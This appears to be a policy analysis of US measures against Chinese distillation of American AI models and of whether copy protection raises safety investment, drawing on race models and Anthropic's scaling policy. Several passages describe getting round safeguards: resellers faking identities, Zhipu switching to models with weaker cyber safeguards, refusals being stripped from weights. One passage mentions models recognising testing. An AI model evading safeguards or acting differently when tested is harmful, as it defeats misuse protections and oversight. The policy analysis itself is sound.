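According to Fedasiuk, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened on 21 July to sanction Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". Bessent also said the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. But watermarks wouldn't show that the laboratories had obtained the American models' outputs by fraud.

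*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the government still hadn't put any company on the list over distillation. The government added seven Southeast Asian companies on 23 November, including Megaspeed, a data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

Zhipu's record is a reason to doubt that adding a company to the Entity List would do much. Zhipu is already on the list, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes in a joint report with the House's China committee. Yet Anthropic says Zhipu made millions of requests to Claude in June and July, and in August the company released GLM-5.3. A listing makes it harder for Zhipu to buy American goods openly, but it doesn't help identify Zhipu when it uses a reseller's false account.

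An asset freeze would go further. Just Security says it would affect payments, hosting and licensing, which would give the government more leverage over Alibaba, which has American investors and operations, than over a start-up with neither. But it would also hurt American firms. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If the government froze Moonshot's assets, Anysphere would have to work out whether it could legally keep using a model it had already downloaded and altered. Just Security recommends giving such companies time to wind down their arrangements, and issuing general licences for uses the government doesn't mean to stop.

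The House's China committee also recommended in a report that cases be referred to the Justice Department for prosecution and that model extraction be treated as industrial espionage, according to the Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

### Checking who the customer is

H.R. 8283 would have the government publish advice on spotting fraudulent accounts, but it wouldn't require AI companies to verify their customers. If Congress did require this, resellers would already have experience evading identity checks. Uren describes suppliers who provide foreign phone numbers, make fake identity documents and, if those fail, travel to low-income countries to recruit real people to complete the checks in person.

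Identity checks can still make copying more expensive. The accounts in Anthropic's June letter averaged about 1,150 exchanges each. If recruiting a person to open an account cost $100, that would add almost 9 cents to each exchange, compared with a list price of 15 cents for a 10,000-token exchange with Claude Opus. If Anthropic banned the account after 100 exchanges, the $100 would add a dollar to each. Identity checks therefore raise the cost of copying much more when the provider bans fraudulent accounts quickly.

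### Shutting off a model

The American government also placed export controls on the models themselves, restricting Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until the end of June. Uren thinks the controls probably would have prevented distillation of the two models, but only because almost no one could use the models while the controls were in place.

Controls on two models also leave copiers able to distill many others, such as Claude Opus. To stop distillation this way, the government would have to restrict every model good enough to be worth learning from, and the American industry would lose most of its foreign revenue. Filters may achieve some of the same effect with much less lost revenue, if Anthropic is right that they made Zhipu give up on Fable.

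### Chips

Chinese companies can't freely buy the most advanced American chips, but for years many rented them from data centres in other countries. In mid-November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using remote access to get round the existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says it took effect on 19 November.

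Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The limit equals the computing power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers computing power provided to anyone who trains models on a Chinese company's behalf. If a data centre won't give information about its customers, the government presumes the supplier knew of a forbidden use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company.

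The limit leaves enough computing power for distillation. The 5,000 chip-hours used to create DeepSeek's R1 examples would take less than seven hours on 750 comparable chips. The $5.6 million that DeepSeek says it spent on training V3 would buy 2.8 million chip-hours at a rental price of $2 an hour, or about five months on 750 chips. The rule therefore mainly restricts pre-training and large-scale reinforcement learning, which a laboratory must do itself however many of Claude's answers it has collected. It may also make those answers more valuable, because a laboratory with fewer chips has more to gain from distillation.

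The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that the Commerce Department used to advise that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the data centre ships nothing to the customer. It adds that the department supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers. The department now holds that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A data centre that relied on the old advice could cite it as a defence in court.

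US chip policy has also been inconsistent. Lau and colleagues report that, according to licensing records released in November, by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. Alibaba was cleared to buy 75,000, about 100 times as many as the new rule lets it rent from a data centre without a licence. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chips to China.

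### Refusing to buy Chinese models

On 20 November the chairmen of the House's homeland security and China committees called for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and federal contract work. They also want to remove the models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Federal civilian agencies already exclude DeepSeek.

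A ban like this would reduce what a Chinese company earns from its models, but it would apply equally to models built without distillation. It would also be hard to enforce because, as the chairmen themselves point out, anyone can download an open-weight model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

Most American demand is outside the government. In August, 60% of the tokens that Americans sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Uren (2026) reports these figures in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* and thinks the chairmen's best idea is to build a competitive American open-weight model. This would give companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's models for customer support, a domestic alternative. But Chinese laboratories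 could also download the model, with no need for false accounts.

### Would pressure work?

Fedasiuk believes Washington should use its existing legal powers to punish the laboratories. He expects this to slow Chinese progress but not stop it, because he thinks the laboratories' own engineering explains more of their success than many officials admit. He also rejects a ban on distillation as unenforceable, since any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data.

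Uren objects that the laboratories are only some of the resellers' customers. The resellers would stay in business and still have saved conversations to sell even if every laboratory stopped buying access from them. He expects the market to adjust to anything short of an outright ban.

Uren and Fedasiuk partly agree. Fedasiuk proposes sanctioning specific companies, and Uren also thinks that acting against specific companies is more promising than trying to break up the market. They mainly disagree about whether Washington can and will do it. Uren predicted in July that the administration would not risk its relationship with China to impose such sanctions. The shelved June listings support that prediction, as does the lack of any listing over distillation by mid-October. His prediction about the market remains untested, because nobody has yet punished a laboratory with as much to lose as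 Alibaba and tracked its traffic afterward.

China also has some leverage. Its Ministry of Commerce has threatened countermeasures, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Such a restriction would hurt American companies that depend on new releases, though they could keep running any model they had already downloaded. At the July talks in Chengdu, Chinese officials were privately open to acting against intellectual-property theft. Just Security sees room for a bargain because H.R. 8283 would allow, but not require, the president to impose sanctions. Laboratories that gave up their false accounts could escape punishment. American providers might be able to see that traffic had fallen, but they couldn't easily check whether a laboratory was buying records of conversations with their models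 instead.

Some Americans oppose firm action for other reasons. Fedasiuk reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price. Huang has an interest in this because wider use of open models brings Nvidia more customers for its chips. The investor Bill Gurley argued that treating open models as a danger to be licensed contradicts the free-market principles behind American innovation. Neither argument justifies using stolen payment cards, and a law that banned only deception would still let people use open models.

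The worry about competition is harder to answer. Fedasiuk warns that an industry built around models nobody can distil would protect two or three leading companies at the expense of every other developer. H.R. 8283 would add to that protection by letting those companies decide, through their terms of service, which foreign rivals the government could punish.

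## Whether protection from copying increases investment in safety

Protection from copying should raise the leading developers' profits, and some of the extra money might pay for safety research. The argument that it would has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Copying reduces what a developer earns from a new model.
2. A developer that earns less does less research.
3. Its safety research shrinks along with the rest.
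4. Protecting developers from copying therefore leads to more safety research.

The reasoning comes from the economics of appropriability, the share of an innovation's value that the innovator can keep. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that private companies invest too little in research because others can use a discovery at almost no cost once it exists. Charging for the discovery pays the inventor but excludes people who could have used it for free. William Nordhaus later analysed this trade-off for patents. A longer patent encourages more invention, but customers pay monopoly prices for longer, so the best patent has a limited life.

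Arrow and Nordhaus were writing about inventions in general. Research that makes AI models more capable may also make them more dangerous, so it isn't obvious that AI companies do too little of it. Safety research fits Arrow's argument better, since most of the people who benefit when a developer avoids a disaster are not its customers. But the developer couldn't charge those people even if nobody copied its models. Arrow proposed that governments and other non-profit bodies pay for research, and they could pay for safety research directly.

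### What copying costs the leader

The first premise is plausible. If distillation saves a competitor as much time and money as Anthropic says, the competitor can charge less.

*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) models a market with one leader and one competitor. Each customer has a sensitivity to quality, *s*, and gets a benefit of *s* × quality − price from a model. Customers buy the model with the larger benefit, or buy nothing if both benefits are negative.

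Suppose there are 1,000 potential customers whose values of *s* are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The leader's model has a quality of 10 and costs $4. The competitor's qualities and prices in the table are invented.

| Competitor | Leader's customers | Competitor's customers | Leader's revenue | Competitor's revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 600 | 0 | $2,400 | $0 |
| Trains without distillation: quality 4, price $1 | 500 | 250 | $2,000 | $250 |
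| Distils the leader's model: quality 6, price $1.50 | 375 | 375 | $1,500 | $562.50 |

Distillation costs the leader $500 in this example. The $900 difference between the first and last rows also includes losses from customers the competitor would have taken without distillation. Sen and colleagues find that customers can gain from distillation because it improves the competitor's model.

Anthropic's finances show no obvious sign of such a loss. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, citing the company's October filing to go public, reports that revenue had risen 1,300% in a year. The filing also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes this to the company's rising value, which forced it to revalue notes it had issued. Mowshowitz puts cash flow for the same period at positive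 $3.9 billion and says Anthropic still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised.

Anthropic's revenue might have grown even faster without copying, but with $131 billion on hand, the company doesn't have to cut its safety research for lack of money. That could change, because it has also agreed to spend $475 billion on computing capacity over the next decade, most of which it can't cancel. A smaller developer with less cash would feel a loss of revenue sooner.

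### Where the extra money would go

A company protected from copying need not spend its profits on safety. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's IPO filing as saying that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Anthropic also acknowledges that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

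*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that each laboratory puts 50% of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety. If a developer divided its extra money the same way, it would spend $10 on capability research for every $1 on safety.

Less capability research might reduce the danger, because safety researchers would have more time before each new level of capability. In Gan's model, three laboratories compete to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A laboratory that gets there earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all. The table shows how the results change when Gan varies the advantage of a head start or the number of laboratories.

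| Case | Share of computing power for capability research | Months to reach the goal | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three laboratories | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three, with a head start half as valuable | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
| Three, with a head start twice as valuable | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Two laboratories | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |

Copying makes a head start less valuable, so it should slow the race, while protection should speed it up. Protection might also drive some competitors out, which would slow the race again. Gan's formula allows a comparison of the two effects. It gives the smallest fall in risk for which a laboratory would accept another month of delay:

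hurdle = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

*N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), *κ* is the value of a one-month head start (7.5%), and *π* is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. With three laboratories, *π* is 0.5 and the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. If protection removed one laboratory, raising *π* to 0.6, but also doubled *κ* to 15%, the hurdle would rise to 0.5% + 15% × 0.6, or 9.5% a month, and the two remaining laboratories would race harder than the original three.

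These numbers are illustrative, and Gan takes the 75% starting risk from another group's scenario. The model also leaves out revenue from customers and fixes the share spent on safety, so it can't show whether a developer that lost revenue would cut its safety team. It does show that the second premise could be true and still not count in favour of protection, because the world may be safer if copying leads to less capability research.

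### What two months of testing cost

Developers also invest in safety by delaying a model's release to test it further. Suppose a new model earns its developer an extra $100 million a month until a competitor matches it. The developer can release it on 1 January, or test it for two more months and release it on 1 March.

| How competitors catch up | Extra revenue if released on 1 January | Extra revenue if released on 1 March | Cost of the delay |
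| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A competitor finishes its own model on 1 July | $600 million | $400 million | $200 million |
| A copier catches up six months after the release | $600 million | $600 million | Only the wait |
| A copier catches up three months after the release | $300 million | $300 million | Only the wait |
| A competitor finishes on 1 July, and a copier needs three months | $300 million | $300 million | Only the wait |
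| A competitor that has copied older models finishes on 1 May | $400 million | $200 million | $200 million |

If a competitor will finish on 1 July whatever the developer does, two months of testing cost the developer a third of its extra revenue. But a copier can't start until the release, so testing delays the copier by two months as well. The developer earns the same $600 million two months later, which costs it about $12 million at an interest rate of 1% a month. A faster copier halves the revenue but doesn't make the delay more expensive.

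The fourth case is the most awkward for the argument, because protection would make the developer richer but also give it a stronger reason to hurry. Stopping the copier would double the developer's extra revenue to $600 million, but the competitor's arrival on 1 July would then set the deadline. Two months of testing would cost $200 million instead of almost nothing.

Copying older models works differently, because it can bring forward a competitor's own release. In the last row, the delay still costs $200 million, but that is half of the extra revenue instead of a third. Chinese laboratories may fit both patterns. MiniMax allegedly moved to a new Claude model within a day of its release, and any laboratory can train its next model on answers it has already collected.

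Real markets are more complicated than this. Some customers stay for a while after a competitor arrives, and the rest of the industry determines when a model becomes outdated, so even a developer whose only competitors are copiers would lose something by waiting.

### Whether a lead makes developers more careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model in favour of protecting a lead, and it predates the current dispute. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' "enmity", *e*, measures how much they mind losing. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers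 another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level *s*. To overtake it, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team. Overtaking isn't worthwhile if *s* − Δ is no higher than this, so the leader can choose any safety level up to:

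*s* = Δ / *e*

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If copying halves the lead to 0.15, the safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. They also find that adding more teams usually increases the danger.

This supports protecting a lead against a rival that could win by skipping precautions. A copier that has to wait for the leader's release can't finish first, even if it skips them all. The formula therefore applies to a laboratory that uses copied data to advance its own research, and much less to one that only copies released models.

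*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change how fast they develop AI. Safety advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster begins when the leading company's capability exceeds it. Both companies race if the risk is low, but if it is high they can restrain themselves without government rules, because a disaster would end both companies' profits. When they show this restraint, the leader moves ahead by a chosen distance and then pauses until safety or its competitor catches up. Copying would shorten that pause by helping the competitor catch up, but the restraint could continue, because companies with equal capability also pause when they aren't too far ahead of safety.

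In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a game. Those who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. If companies behave like these participants, protecting the leader from copying could make it more careful and the companies behind it less careful.

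### Anthropic's promise to delay

Anthropic's safety policy reflects the importance of a lead over competitors. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, makes such a delay depend on competitors. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

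The promises about competitors cover three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | To delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed the competitors' overall reduction in risk, delaying if necessary |
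| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

A "highly capable" model is, roughly, one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. If a Chinese laboratory could quickly distil such a model, Anthropic might decide that it no longer had a significant lead, and the first promise would lapse. This is direct evidence that a lead matters to at least one developer's commitments.

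It is weaker evidence for protection against distillation, because stopping Chinese laboratories from copying Claude wouldn't lengthen Anthropic's lead over OpenAI or Google. The second promise depends on competitors being careful, not on Anthropic having a lead, so a rule requiring all of them to adopt safeguards would also hold Anthropic to a higher standard.

The policy is also voluntary, and Anthropic can change it again. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July, and that version's contents still list the promises about competitors. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that Anthropic won't slow frontier development on its own.

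### Zhipu gives up on Fable

Safety spending can also protect revenue directly. According to Anthropic's September report, before Zhipu released GLM-5.3, it used public data on software flaws to write hacking exercises and wanted an American model's solutions to train on. Zhipu first tried Fable, but Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks hampered the attempt, and Zhipu eventually gave up. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. The other company's model solved the exercises, and Opus mainly graded its answers.

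If this account is right, developers have a commercial reason to pay for safeguards against misuse, even without new legal protection. This incentive applies only to subjects where the valuable skill is also dangerous, such as hacking but not mathematics.

The safeguards also didn't end the copying, because Zhipu switched to another teacher model, and GLM-5.3 still turned out to be very good at hacking. A developer can protect its own revenue by having better safeguards than its competitors, but society needs even the weakest safeguards to be good enough. Anthropic is the only source for this episode, and the account reflects well on its most expensive safeguards.

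### What protection could make worse

Sen and colleagues show that if the leading provider can detect distillation reliably, a large enough penalty will deter it completely, but the leader can then charge monopoly prices. They suggest that the leader could instead distil its own model and sell the result cheaply. The smaller model would compete with the copier for the same customers and preserve more of the benefit to users. Whether this is profitable depends on how cheaply the leader can make and run the smaller model.

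A developer may also restrict access for reasons unrelated to safety. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that controlled access protects subscription revenue and usage data, and keeps customers dependent on the developer, whether or not it gives defenders any extra time. A developer with these incentives may keep its model more closed than would be best for society.

Secrecy can make it harder for competitors to restrain each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a fixed time, because a company can build a bigger lead before its competitor notices. A company can hide reasoning traces from customers without hiding how capable its model is, but if it is worried about copying, it might also delay releases, publish less about its internal models, or give outside safety researchers less access.

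Some copying is good for safety. Anthropic's third promise amounts to copying a competitor's better protections, and its policy would work less well if the competitor kept them secret. Tang and Yen's experiments suggest that distillation can also pass on some of a teacher model's caution, though not reliably.

### Designs that serve both aims

Governments and developers could try to protect revenue and improve safety at the same time.

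| Design | Who gains | Who pays | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal protection only for developers that meet safety duties | Developers that comply, and the public if the duties work | Developers, through audits and later releases | Audits become a formality |
| Exemptions for safety research | Outside researchers, and people who rely on their findings | Developers, which provide access and risk leaks | Copiers pose as researchers |
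| Licensed distillation with required safeguards | Smaller developers, and leaders that collect fees | Licensees, through fees and testing | Leaders refuse to license competitors |
| Free sharing of safety tools | Developers that couldn't afford to build them, and their users | Whoever builds the tools | Attackers study the tools, or developers use them to move faster |
| Duties on whoever releases a model | People whom misuse would harm | Developers, including those of open-weight models | Foreign or anonymous developers ignore the duties |

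Under **conditional protection**, Congress could let a developer sue over distillation only if the developer passed safety audits. This would give companies a reason to keep promises that are now voluntary. In September, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and such audits but, as Gan notes, sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. In Gan's model, making every laboratory devote 25% of its computing power to safety cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, even though the laboratories respond by racing faster. A duty that also limited their speed would reduce the risk much more.

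The condition should apply only to commercial remedies, such as damages. If the government also stopped acting against fraud and theft when the victim had failed an audit, the least careful developer's models would be the easiest to copy. The protection could also be limited to models with potentially harmful capabilities, since protecting other models from copying mainly serves the developer's business. In 2024 Anthropic dropped protection against distillation from its security standard for less capable models because they hadn't reached potentially harmful levels of capability.

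Research exemptions would stop developers from banning or suing outsiders who test their models in good faith. But permission to test a model doesn't help much if its weights and reasoning are hidden. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes that developers publish small models resembling their frontier ones, without revealing sensitive training methods or giving away the full capabilities. Researchers could then study the weights directly. The proposal would eventually make publication compulsory above a set threshold. Its main weakness is that a small model may not show the behaviours researchers most need to study, such as recognising when someone is testing it.

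The example with 1,000 customers shows why a leader may refuse to license distillation. Distillation cost the leader $500 but raised the competitor's revenue by only $312.50, so no fee would satisfy both unless distillation also saved the competitor at least $187.50 in development costs. Licences should be easier to agree on when the student model won't compete with the teacher, as with a hospital's model for summarising medical records.

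A licence could require the student model to pass safety tests after its final round of training, since refusals that survive distillation can weaken with further training. It would also have to restrict the release of the student's weights, because anyone who downloaded them could remove the refusals without being bound by the licence.

**Sharing safety tools** applies Arrow's point about the low cost of reusing a discovery. An existing filter costs little to copy, although running it still takes computing power. Developers may use some of the added safety to move faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept the same pace. They speed up, so the risk falls only to 66%, but most of the benefit remains. A company may still want to keep its filter secret if the filter drives copiers to competitors, as Fable's reportedly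 did. If those competitors had had equally good filters, Zhipu could not have switched to copying them, so governments have a reason to pay for sharing.

**Duties on whoever releases a model** would apply regardless of how the developer trained it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* explains that developers may release weights too freely because an open model can undercut a competitor's product or become a technical standard, while other people suffer the harm from misuse. Such a duty could require the developer to show, before publishing the weights, what the model can do once someone has removed its refusals. It would have covered GLM-5.3 whether or not Zhipu had distilled Claude, and it doesn't rely on anyone spending protected profits on safety. But Zhipu is in Beijing, so the Chinese government would have to enforce the duty, and no one could recall copies already downloaded.
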